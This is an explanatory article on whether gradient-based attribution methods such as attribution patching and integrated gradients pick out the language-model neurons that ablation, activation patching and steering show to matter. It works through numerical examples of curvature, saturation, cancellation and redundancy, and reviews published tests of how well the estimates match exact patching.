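# Whether gradient-based attribution identifies the neurons that causally control model behaviour

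## What the question asks

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to a particular output. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, apply it to language models largely because testing each part directly takes far more computation. A language model's feed-forward layers contain hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. To measure one neuron's effect on the model's behaviour directly, a researcher has to change that neuron and run the model again, then repeat the process for the next neuron. Gradient-based attribution scores every neuron at once with a single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust a network). It is not clear that the neurons with high scores are the ones that change the behaviour when a researcher intervenes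 on them, or that neurons with scores near zero are safe to ignore.

Researchers want the shortcut because testing every neuron directly would take so many runs. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) identifies 4,587 neurons as roughly the most influential 1 per cent for addition in GPT-J, an open model from 2021, which implies a total of about 460,000. That total covers a single token position, and a neuron has a separate activation at every token of the prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each combination would need its own run, and researchers usually want an average over many prompts as well.

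### A model that answers "a+b="

Arithmetic is a convenient running example because the answers are short and undisputed. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's open model Llama3-8B four-token prompts, each consisting of a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The model treats every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so the correct completion of "21 + 17 =" is the single token "38".

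While it processes the prompt, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention blocks add information from other positions. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, work on each position separately, and the neurons are their hidden units. For one feed-forward block at one position, leaving out constant terms,

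output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

Here h₁ is the activation of neuron 1, a single number that varies with the prompt, and v₁ is its write direction, a vector that stays fixed after training. The neuron can therefore only add a multiple of this fixed vector to the residual stream. Its effect on the answer depends on how the rest of the model processes that addition.

Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that activates strongly on subtraction prompts whose result lies between 150 and 180. Its write direction promotes the number tokens in that range, so on "226 − 68 =" it slightly raises the scores of the right answer, 158, and nearby numbers. Many such neurons together produce the answer. But some of the influential neurons depend on only one of the two numbers in the prompt, and their write directions often encode features for later layers to process rather than answer tokens.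 These neurons affect the output indirectly, which will matter for gradients.

Researchers also use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the feed-forward block's output vector. The choice of definition can affect how many neurons are needed to account for a model's behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred times fewer hidden units than output coordinates on a grammar task that involved choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject.

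After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more probable. To study a behaviour, researchers reduce the logits to one number, the behaviour metric. In the running example, a contrasting prompt is "21 + 27 =", whose answer is 48. A natural metric is the logit of "38" minus the logit of "48". It is positive when "38", the answer to the original prompt, has the higher logit, and negative when "48" does.

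The choice of metric can change which neurons look important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference because it is continuous and roughly linear in the residual stream, and because the effect of a neuron that merely raises the logits of all numbers cancels out. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is worse still for exploratory work, since it misses neurons that help without changing the answer. However, if the model strongly prefers the wrong answer, almost any damage will lower that answer's logit and make the logit difference look better, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. Nikankin and colleagues instead ranked neurons by relative changes in the probabilities of the two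 answers.

### Scores from one backward pass

The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric would change if that one activation rose slightly and the later layers recomputed everything that depends on it. In training, the backward pass computes gradients with respect to the model's weights. In attribution, the weights stay fixed, and researchers collect the gradients with respect to the activations.

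A made-up neuron, read at the "=" token, has activation h = 2.0 on "21 + 17 =" and h′ = 0.5 on "21 + 27 =". The slope g on "21 + 17 =" is 0.3. Three common scores can be calculated from these numbers.

| Score | Formula | Value for this neuron | Experiment it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | g | 0.3 | A very small increase in the activation, per unit |
| Gradient times activation | h × g | 0.6 | Setting the activation to zero (the score is the expected loss) |
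| Attribution patching | (h′ − h) × g | −0.45 | Replacing the activation with its value from the other prompt |

The plain gradient ignores how active the neuron is. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the metric would fall if the neuron were set to zero. Attribution patching instead estimates how the metric would change if the neuron had its activation from the contrasting prompt, so it gives zero to any neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts, however large the gradient. All three scores extrapolate linearly from a single point. Integrated gradients, a fourth score, averages the gradient along a path between two activations or inputs, which requires several backward passes (ten in the experiments of Arora and colleagues).

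These scores can rank neurons quite differently. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5.0 on every addition prompt, roughly signalling that the task is addition. Gradient times activation may rank it near the top, but attribution patching between "21 + 17 =" and "21 + 27 =" gives it a score of zero because its activation is the same on both prompts.

*Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda's 2023 write-up of work he did at Anthropic in early 2022, gave the method its name and established it in the study of language models. Kramár and colleagues trace the same first-order estimate to papers from 2016 and 2017. Nanda argued for the method mainly because it takes less computation. Exact patching takes a forward pass for each activation, whereas the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them together. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, he estimated a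 30,000-fold reduction in computation for attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. The same arithmetic gives a reduction of more than seven million-fold for that model's 307,200 neurons.

Nanda presented the method modestly, as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggested patching the activations with the highest scores exactly. A false positive then wastes one run, but a false negative, a neuron with a large real effect and a score near zero, is more serious because nobody goes back to test it. Nanda expected the estimate to do badly in computations that rely heavily on feed-forward layers, where a unit may be in a flat part of its response and have almost no slope. He wrote that he was "not sure how well it works in practice" for individual neurons.

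### What counts as control

A score needs an experiment to check it against, and researchers use three kinds of intervention for this.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a neuron by setting the neuron's activation to zero or to an average value. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Researchers often ablate neurons in groups. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier studies found that ablating a sparse set of arithmetic neurons severely impairs a model's arithmetic and leaves many of its other abilities comparatively intact. Nikankin and colleagues instead kept about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, and set the rest of the neurons in those layers to their averages. The model still answered correctly. Ablation removes everything an activation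 carries, so it may show that a neuron is necessary for "21 + 17 =" without showing whether the neuron helps with the sum or helps the model recognise numbers at all.

Activation patching is more selective. In the running example, a researcher runs "21 + 27 =" and saves the activations, then runs "21 + 17 =" with one neuron's activation replaced by its saved value and measures the metric. Suppose the metric is 6.0 without the patch and 5.5 with it. The exact effect is −0.5, so the estimate of −0.45 was close. Such an experiment can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts of the model that handle language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. They recommend exploring with prompts that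 differ in one narrow respect, then confirming a finding with a wide range of prompts and many components patched at once. Either way, the result may not hold for prompts outside the experiment.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Putting the contrasting activation into the original run, as above, tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising puts the original activation into the contrasting run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) uses denoising on addition problems in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with 1,000 pairs of prompts for each task.

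Restoring a neuron's value and corrupting it can give different results. If the right answer requires two neurons together, corrupting either one damages the answer, but restoring one has no effect while the other still has the wrong value. If either neuron is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one has no effect. A null result in one direction therefore does not show that a neuron has no causal role. Attribution patching also depends on direction, because it uses the gradient from the run that receives the patch.

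In steering, the new activation need not come from a real prompt. The researcher sets the activation to a chosen value, or adds to it, often going well beyond its normal range, and looks at what the model writes. If r is the residual stream and v the neuron's write direction, the intervention replaces r with r + tv, where t is the size of the push. Arora and colleagues steered small groups of neurons in a model that had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, and this changed its answers. A neuron is a controller if steering it changes the model's behaviour while the text stays coherent. The text must stay coherent because a large enough push will reduce almost any output to gibberish.

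"Causally controls" means something different under each intervention. Under ablation, it means that removing the neuron impairs the behaviour. Under patching, it means that the neuron carries some of the information that distinguishes two particular prompts. Under steering, it means only that setting the neuron's activation can change the behaviour, even if the model never normally uses the neuron that way.

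A neuron may have an activation of zero on both "21 + 17 =" and "21 + 27 =". Ablating it to zero or patching its activation from one prompt into the other then changes nothing, and gradient times activation and attribution patching correctly estimate these effects as zero. But forcing the same neuron to a high value might still make the model multiply instead of add, and a researcher looking for neurons that can control the model would then call the zero score a false negative. A gradient score can therefore fail because the linear approximation is a poor estimate of the intended experiment, or because the researcher wanted the result of a different experiment. More accurate gradients would help only with the first problem.

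### The origin of the dispute

Since 2023, researchers have mostly used attribution patching as Nanda proposed. Kramár and colleagues use it to decide which activations to patch first, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as a quick way to find candidates for exact patching to confirm. Liu's *Leverage Is Not Reach* (June 2026) makes a sharper challenge, claiming that local gradient attribution "anti-predicts control", meaning that it tends to rank the true controllers low. Liu's claim is about steering, while Nanda offered a stand-in for patching, so the two positions are less opposed than they sound. Evidence that gradients do well at one task does not settle how well they do at the other.

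## When a small gradient can go with a large effect

A gradient gives the metric's response to a very small change in a neuron's activation, but ablation, patching and steering all make changes of some definite size. Let M(t) be the behaviour metric after a researcher adds t to one activation and the later layers recompute. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function by powers of t, gives

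M(t) = M(0) + αt + ½βt² + …

α is the gradient, called g in the earlier example, and β is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the activation changes. An estimate from a single gradient keeps only the αt term, so for changes of equal size it ranks neurons by α alone.

### Slope and curvature

Take two made-up neurons whose responses have no terms beyond t².

| Neuron | α | β | First-order estimate at t = 4 | True effect at t = 4 |
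|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 4.08 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

For neuron A, the slope contributes 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 and the curvature contributes ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4, for a total effect of 4.08. For neuron B, the slope contributes 2.0 and the curvature subtracts 0.8, for a total of 1.2. The gradient-based estimate is therefore 25 times larger for B than for A, although A's effect is more than three times B's.

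The gradient ranking is still correct for small changes. As t increases from 0, neuron B has the larger effect until t = 1.6, where both effects are about 0.67. The correct order depends on the size of the change, so a researcher who patches in a slightly different activation and one who steers far beyond the normal range could correctly rank the same two neurons in opposite orders. The direction of the change matters too. At t = −4, neuron A raises the metric by 3.92, although its gradient predicts a small fall.

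*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a reliability score as the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For a single neuron, the score is |βt| / (2|α|), which grows in proportion to the size of the intervention. Neuron A reaches a score of 1 at t = 0.08. At t = 4, the score is 50 for neuron A and 0.4 for neuron B.

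Zhang and Wang also propose adding the curvature term to the estimate, which takes one more backward pass. For neuron A this would give exactly 4.08, because the example has no terms beyond t². In a real model an error remains. They bound it by L|t|³/6, where L limits how quickly the curvature changes between the old and new activations. Doubling the change in activation multiplies this bound by eight. Splitting the change into K equal steps and correcting at each step divides the bound by K².

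The curvature comes from later components that read the residual stream, such as attention, normalisation and the activation functions of later neurons. It does not come from the neuron's own activation function, because the activation is already that function's output. Kramár and colleagues deliberately took the activation at this point because doing so makes the response more linear, which improves the estimate without changing the result of an exact patch.

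The intervention adds tv to the residual stream, where v is the write direction. If G is the gradient of the metric with respect to the residual stream and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then α = v·G and β = vᵀHv. The neuron's gradient, α, is zero whenever v is at right angles to G, whatever the value of β. Liu reports neurons of roughly this kind, which steer a model effectively although their gradients are near zero.

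### Why a slope can be close to zero

The best-known cause is saturation, where the metric has stopped responding to further increases. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) already warned that gradient scores can mislead where the local gradient is zero, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a minimal example:

M = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, M rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times activation. Yet ablating x lowers M from 1 to 0. The zero gradient still correctly predicts that steering x above 2 would not change M.

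In a language model, attention is an obvious place to find a small gradient with a large effect. An attention head converts scores for the available tokens into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If a score is 6 above the level that gives a weight of one half, its weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching a neuron then lowers the score by 8, the estimate from the gradient is that the weight will fall by 0.02, but it actually falls by 0.88.

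The slope is also zero when the activation has not yet reached a threshold. If M = max(0, t − 3), adding 1 or 2 to the neuron leaves the metric unchanged, while adding 5 raises it by 2. The slope and curvature at t = 0 are both zero, so a second-order correction does not improve the estimate.

A gradient can give a poor estimate even when the activation function is smooth, as it often is in real models. GPT-2 uses GELU, a rounded version of max(0, x). Suppose steering an early neuron raises the input of a later GELU neuron from −3 to 2. The later neuron's activation rises by 1.96. The slope at −3 is about −0.012, so the first-order estimate of the change is −0.06, which has the wrong sign. Adding the curvature term moves the estimate to −0.45, which is even further off. Thresholds matter most for steering, because pushing a neuron beyond its normal range can cross a threshold that no ordinary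 prompt would cross.

A neuron's gradient can be small because its effects along different paths cancel, even where every part of the model is responding. The neuron's output reaches the model's output directly along the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Kramár and colleagues write the total gradient as a sum with one term for each subset of the later layers that a path can pass through. A neuron with 12 layers after it has 4,096 such terms, and large positive and negative terms may nearly cancel.

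If every path responded linearly, the small total would be accurate and the neuron would have little effect under patching. The false negative arises because a modest error on one path can be large compared with the total. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of 3.00 and an indirect effect of −2.70, for a true total of 0.30. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, at −2.97, the estimated total is 0.03, a tenth of the true value.

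Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recomputes the estimate and averages the absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 3.00. If the model has 32 layers and the other later paths contribute nothing, the averaged score is about 0.13, which is four times the original estimate but still too low. GradDrop requires a backward pass for every layer.

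Cancellation can also fail when the change to a neuron's activation is larger. Suppose a change of t adds 3t to the metric through the direct path, and a later layer subtracts the same amount, up to a maximum of 3. The gradient at t = 0 is zero, but at t = 4 the metric rises by 12 − 3 = 9. Later layers in trained models do sometimes compensate for earlier changes, which researchers call self-repair.

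Averaging over prompts can also hide a neuron's effect. If patching the neuron raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the mean effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

Redundancy is different because an exact test of a single neuron misses it too. Let a and b be two activations, both equal to 1, and let

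M = min(1, a + b)

The gradients of the metric M with respect to neurons a and b are both zero, because a + b is 2 and small changes leave the sum above 1, where M stays at 1. Ablating either neuron alone also leaves M at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses this small network to show that gradients and single perturbations can both miss the same effect. Here the gradient correctly predicts that each single ablation will have no effect, so checking it against exact patching of one neuron at a time would reveal no error.

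Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising does reveal such neurons. So does the gradient at a = b = 0, where it is 1 for each neuron. But *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) observes that most methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that together carry out a task, rely on noising, and concludes that these methods cannot fully recover such an OR gate. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know all of them.

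Testing neurons jointly soon becomes impractical. GPT-J's roughly 460,000 neurons at one token position form about 106 billion pairs, and three or more neurons may be redundant together. Zhang and Wang write interactions between components as products of two changes and a second derivative, but they do not measure them because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of components. Measuring them would not help in the example above, where that second derivative is zero at a = b = 1.

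### Large gradients with small effects

A large gradient can also go with a small effect. The effect of neuron B peaks at 1.25 when t = 5 and is back to zero at t = 10, where the first-order estimate is 5. Thresholds can cause an even sharper error. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit whose output is max(0, x − 10). Gradient times activation is zero just below x = 10 but jumps to 10.1 at x = 10.1, where removing x would only lower the output from 0.1 to zero.

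A neuron can have a larger plain gradient without having a larger effect, because the gradient α = v·G is proportional to the length of the write direction v. Suppose two neurons write in the same direction, one with a vector of length 2 and a typical activation of 0.3, the other with a vector of length 0.2 and a typical activation of 3. Both typically add a vector of length 0.6 to the residual stream, so ablating either has the same effect, but the first neuron's gradient is ten times as large. Gradient times activation removes this difference, and so does attribution patching if the two neurons' activations change in the same proportion.

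For steering, whether the tenfold difference in gradients is misleading depends on how the researcher sets the size of the push. Adding 1 to both activations moves the residual stream ten times as far through the first neuron as through the second. If the researcher instead adjusts each push so that the vector tv has the same length for both neurons, their effects are identical and the difference in gradients is misleading.

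A long write direction also reaches its limit sooner. Later layers normalise the residual stream before reading it, which keeps its direction and discards most of the information about its length. Liu expresses the size of a push as the ratio s = t|v|/|r|, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream. If v starts at right angles to r, the cosine of the angle between v and the new residual stream is

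s / √(1 + s²)

For small s this is almost equal to s, so the response starts out nearly linear. The cosine is 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.97 at s = 4, and it never exceeds 1. If the metric were proportional to this cosine, the gradient at zero would overstate the effect of a push with s = 4 by a factor of about four. A neuron with a longer write direction has a steeper initial slope but the same upper limit.

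Exact patching exposes these false positives, but Kramár and colleagues note that too many of them can effectively cause false negatives, because the researcher runs out of tests before reaching the neurons that control the behaviour.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients address the weakness of using one point. Let a single neuron move from activation h′ to h while everything that does not depend on it stays fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in the metric is the integral of its slope over that interval:

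M(h) − M(h′) = (h − h′) × (average slope between h′ and h)

The right-hand side is the integrated-gradients score, and it equals the exact effect of the change. For neuron A, the slope rises from 0.02 at t = 0 to 2.02 at t = 4 and averages 1.02, so the score is 4 × 1.02 = 4.08. For neuron B, the average slope is 0.3, so the score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for half of the path from x = 0 to x = 2 and zero for the rest, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

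Researchers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 per cent, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Using too few points can cause errors. In the threshold example M = max(0, t − 3), ten evenly spaced points ending at t = 4 give a score of 1.2 instead of 1, because three of them lie above the threshold.

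However, giving every neuron its own path removes the computational advantage over exact patching. Each point on the path needs a forward and a backward pass for that neuron alone, whereas an exact patch gives the same answer in one forward pass. Zhang and Wang also count the computation for their second-order correction per component, at two backward passes each, so the same comparison applies. Integrated gradients save computation over exact patching only if many neurons share a path, but then the effect computed for each neuron is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

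On a shared path, all the variables move together from their starting values x′ to their final values x. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method this way for the inputs of a network, using a straight line. The score of variable i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂M/∂xᵢ along the path)

When all the variables move, the change in the metric at each step is the sum of the changes due to each variable. Over all the steps, the variables' scores therefore add up to M(x) − M(x′), the effect of changing them all together. This property is known as completeness. A variable's score may still differ from the effect of changing that variable alone.

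Suppose the metric is M = ab, which is nonzero only when both neurons are active, and the activations move together from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope with respect to a is b, which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so a's score is the average, 0.5. By symmetry, b also scores 0.5, and the scores sum to 1, the total change in M. But removing a alone from (1, 1) lowers M from 1 to 0, while adding a alone to (0, 0) has no effect. The score of 0.5 is halfway between these two effects and predicts neither. The plain gradient does better here, because gradient times activation at (1, 1) is exactly 1, which matches the effect of removing a.

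Comparing this metric with two others shows how much information the shared path loses.

| Metric, with a = b = 1 | Gradient times activation of a | Cost of removing a alone | Cost of removing both | Shared-path score of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b): either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½(a + b): each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ab: both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients give the redundant neurons a score of 0.5, while the gradient and single ablation both give them zero. This helps someone looking for every neuron involved. But an essential neuron can also score 0.5, so the score alone can't distinguish essential neurons from dispensable ones.

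The shared path can also produce a false negative. Sundararajan and colleagues consider M = min(x₁, x₂), with both variables starting at 0 and ending at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. On the straight line between those points, x₁ is always the smaller, so it receives the whole score of 1 and x₂ receives zero. Yet ablating x₂ alone would lower M from 1 to 0. Shapley and Shubik's method, from economics, changes the variables one at a time and averages over every possible order, which gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective, but they object that the number of orders becomes enormous with many variables and that changing variables one at a time can create unnatural combinations.

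They justify the straight line with axioms, such as completeness and equal scores for variables with identical roles. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give new sets of axioms that single out the method within a class of attribution methods. None of this affects the example of ab, because the axioms justify a way of dividing up a joint effect, and a neuron's share of that effect is a different quantity from the effect of ablating or steering it.

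A hidden neuron can also receive a score when its activation is the same at both ends of the path. This can happen because a researcher may move the model's inputs along a straight line and let the hidden activations follow. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) extends integrated gradients to hidden layers in this way, treating the score as an integral along whatever curve the activations trace. Take M = ab again, and suppose a rises from 1 to 2 while b is 0, then b rises to 1, then a falls back to 1. The first movement of a contributes nothing and the last contributes −1, so a scores −1, even though patching a between the two endpoints would change nothing.

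Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid both the problem of flat slopes and the need for many gradient evaluations. It compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input and, at each non-linear step, replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. It then combines these ratios in a single backward pass. With a reference of zero, it gives each neuron in the redundant pair a score of 0.5, as integrated gradients does. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Like shared-path integrated gradients, DeepLIFT divides a total among the units, so a unit's score need not match the effect of changing that unit alone.

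The mathematics therefore shows that false negatives are possible, even for methods designed to avoid flat slopes. But a trained model might contain many neurons like A or almost none, and researchers can find out only by measuring the effects of interventions of the size they intend to use.

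## How closely attribution patching matches activation patching

Researchers measure the error of attribution patching by comparing its gradient-based estimates with the exact effects of patching the same components on the same prompts. Several groups have done this since 2023. Their results range from poor to almost perfect agreement, and much of the difference comes from the kind of component they patched.

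### A poor fit with a useful ranking

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to rank all the edges in a model. An edge carries the output of one component to one later component, so patching it directly changes only the later component's input. They kept the highest-ranked edges and compared them with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. Attribution patching recovered the known circuit best on two of the tasks. On the third, the best method was ACDC, an older and much slower procedure that tests edges by activation patching.

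Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact effects on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, because the model was small enough to allow it. The two matched poorly, with a straight-line fit accounting for only 27% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.27). The line's slope was 0.531, from which they inferred that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

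They then examined the worst outliers by moving an edge's activation gradually from its original value to its value on the contrasting prompt, and found that the estimate was too high for these edges. In the example they plot, the metric rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the slope at the start overstated the total change.

The fitted slope is weaker evidence for edges in general. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, swapping the axes gives a second slope, and the product of the two slopes equals R². The second slope is therefore 0.27 / 0.531, or about 0.51, which by the same reasoning would imply that the estimates are only half as large as the exact effects. The estimates and exact effects have about the same overall spread, and both slopes are well below 1 because the two sets of scores agree poorly.

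A ranking can still be useful when R² is low, because a few very large scores can dominate R². Suppose 990 of 1,000 components have no effect and an estimate of zero, while the other ten each have an effect of 1. If the estimate is 1 for nine of those ten and 13 for the last, R² is 0.27, even though the ten highest estimates belong to the ten components that have an effect.

R² can also be high when the ranking is poor. If one component has an effect of 100 and an estimate of 100, while ten others have effects of 1 and estimates of zero, R² is 0.999 but the ranking misses all ten. A researcher who wants a shortlist therefore needs to know how many of the most important components it includes, which R² does not measure.

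The edge scores did separate the important edges from the rest on a second task, indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues caution that circuits found by hand are imperfect. They also found that running ACDC on the edges selected by their gradient scores improved the result, which supports using the gradient to screen components before testing them exactly.

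Some researchers use the KL divergence as the metric, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. With this metric, the gradient gives no information. The KL divergence is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum and every gradient is zero.

The R² of 0.27 does not show how well attribution patching works for neurons. The documentation circuit came from a model with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers, so it had no neurons to patch.

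### False negatives in attention and in neurons

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested neurons in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each neuron at each token as its own component and reported attention components separately. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name Barcelona's country in the original prompt and Beijing's in the contrasting one. The metric was the log probability of the right answer.

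They evaluated the estimates by counting the runs a researcher would need to find the components with the largest exact effects, testing them in order of estimated effect. If the tenth most important neuron ranks 300th by estimated effect, finding the top ten takes at least 300 exact patches. Attribution patching outperformed every alternative they tried, including methods that patch many components together and divide up the effect.

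Attribution patching's worst misses were mostly among queries and keys. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each available token, and these comparisons determine its attention weights. Many of the misses appeared to come from saturated attention weights, where the gradient is close to zero.

The repair calculates this one step exactly instead of estimating it linearly. To score a query, Kramár and colleagues take the query from the contrasting prompt, combine it with the keys from the original prompt and recompute the attention weights. They multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, then add the products. To score a key, they combine the key from the contrasting prompt with the original queries and follow the same steps.

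In the earlier example of a saturated head, patching changed an attention weight from 0.998 to 0.12, but the gradient predicted a fall of only 0.02. If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight, the original estimate is −0.04 and the repaired one is −1.76. Repairing the estimates for all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

This repair does not change neurons' scores, because a neuron can affect the queries and keys of many later heads, and recomputing them all for each neuron would mean rerunning much of the model. A neuron's score therefore still depends on the gradient through the attention weights, and can be too low if the neuron acts mainly through a saturated head.

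The second class of false negative, cancellation between direct and indirect effects, does affect neurons directly. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the resulting estimates. Blocking the neuron's own layer makes its score zero, so the average divides by the number of layers minus one. An implementation that reuses intermediate results needs about half as many backward passes as there are layers.

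On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives among neurons. For two of the three that Kramár and colleagues highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect, so later layers were cancelling most of that direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so this measurement could not show that cancellation caused the false negative.

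Such misses appear to be rare. When Kramár and colleagues required a method to find only 90 per cent of the most important components, the remaining false negatives were a small minority. Cancellation also depended on the pair of prompts. GradDrop was less useful when they averaged over many prompts, as in a neuron test where the model chose between "a" and "an". Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text.

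They also offer a way to bound the effects that a shortlist has missed. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their examples) and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the results for subsets that include it with the results for subsets that do not.

Suppose the metric falls by 2.3 on average when a subset includes a certain neuron and by 2.0 when it does not, and the standard error of the difference is 0.05. The neuron's effect is then about 0.3, and with 99 per cent confidence it is below 0.42. The highest such limit among the remaining components is an upper bound for all of them. This assumes that component effects roughly add up, which is not true of redundant neurons. In one test, the largest real false negative showed up fairly early in the bound. In another test, which had no large false negative, the bound kept falling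 with more samples.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the repairs do little for most neurons. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang report reducing the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4 to 2.9 per cent, but the error for neurons only from 35.2 to 33.8 per cent. They tested their own implementation, which differs from the original method. As they describe it, their GradDrop suppresses the gradient through components whose activation region changes, rather than dropping each layer in turn. They also scored neurons before the activation function, whereas Kramár and colleagues scored them after it.

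Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the ranking repaired with GradDrop to choose which neurons in Gemma-2-9B to patch exactly. The remaining error was almost the same as with the ordinary ranking. On indirect object identification, for example, it was 1.286 per cent instead of 1.292 per cent. However, GradDrop is meant to recover one or two neurons that the ordinary ranking misses, and an average error like this would hardly change if it did.

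### How straight a neuron's response is

Another way to test the linear approximation is to set one neuron to a range of activations and record the output for each. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, did this with prompts that test factual knowledge and reported a "global linear relationship" between activations and outputs. They called the slope of the fitted line the neuron empirical gradient. Measuring it takes many runs per neuron, so they proposed NeurGrad, a faster way to estimate it.

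The preprint *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) shifted activations by up to 2 in either direction and counted a neuron as linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in the output was at least 0.95 over that range. In a test with 1,000 prompts and 100 randomly chosen neurons, 94.8 per cent of neurons in Llama3.2-3B met this standard. Raising the activation increased the probability of the target token for half of the neurons and lowered it for the other half.

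A correlation of 0.95 leaves room for moderate curvature. Suppose a neuron's response to a shift t is αt + ½βt², and the shifts are spread evenly between −2 and 2. The correlation is then

1 / √(1 + 0.27(β/α)²)

The correlation is at least 0.95 as long as β is no more than about 0.64 times α in absolute value. A neuron can therefore pass the test even if, at a shift of 2, its curvature term is about 64 per cent as large as the first-order estimate. Of the two made-up neurons in the previous section, B passes with a correlation of 0.99. Neuron A, whose large effect comes almost entirely from curvature, has a correlation of 0.08.

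The result is good evidence that neurons like A are uncommon for shifts of this size, but a sample of 100 neurons is too small to rule out rare ones. If one neuron in 10,000 were like A, a random sample of 100 would include one only about 1 per cent of the time. The test also does not cover shifts above 2.

The empirical gradient would not identify neuron A either. The curvature raises the metric equally for shifts of +2 and −2, so it doesn't change the slope of a line fitted over a symmetric range. Neuron A's empirical gradient would be 0.02, the same as its ordinary gradient. Fitting over a range helps with other shapes, such as a response that is flat at the starting point but rises with larger increases in activation and falls with larger decreases.

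### The second-order correction

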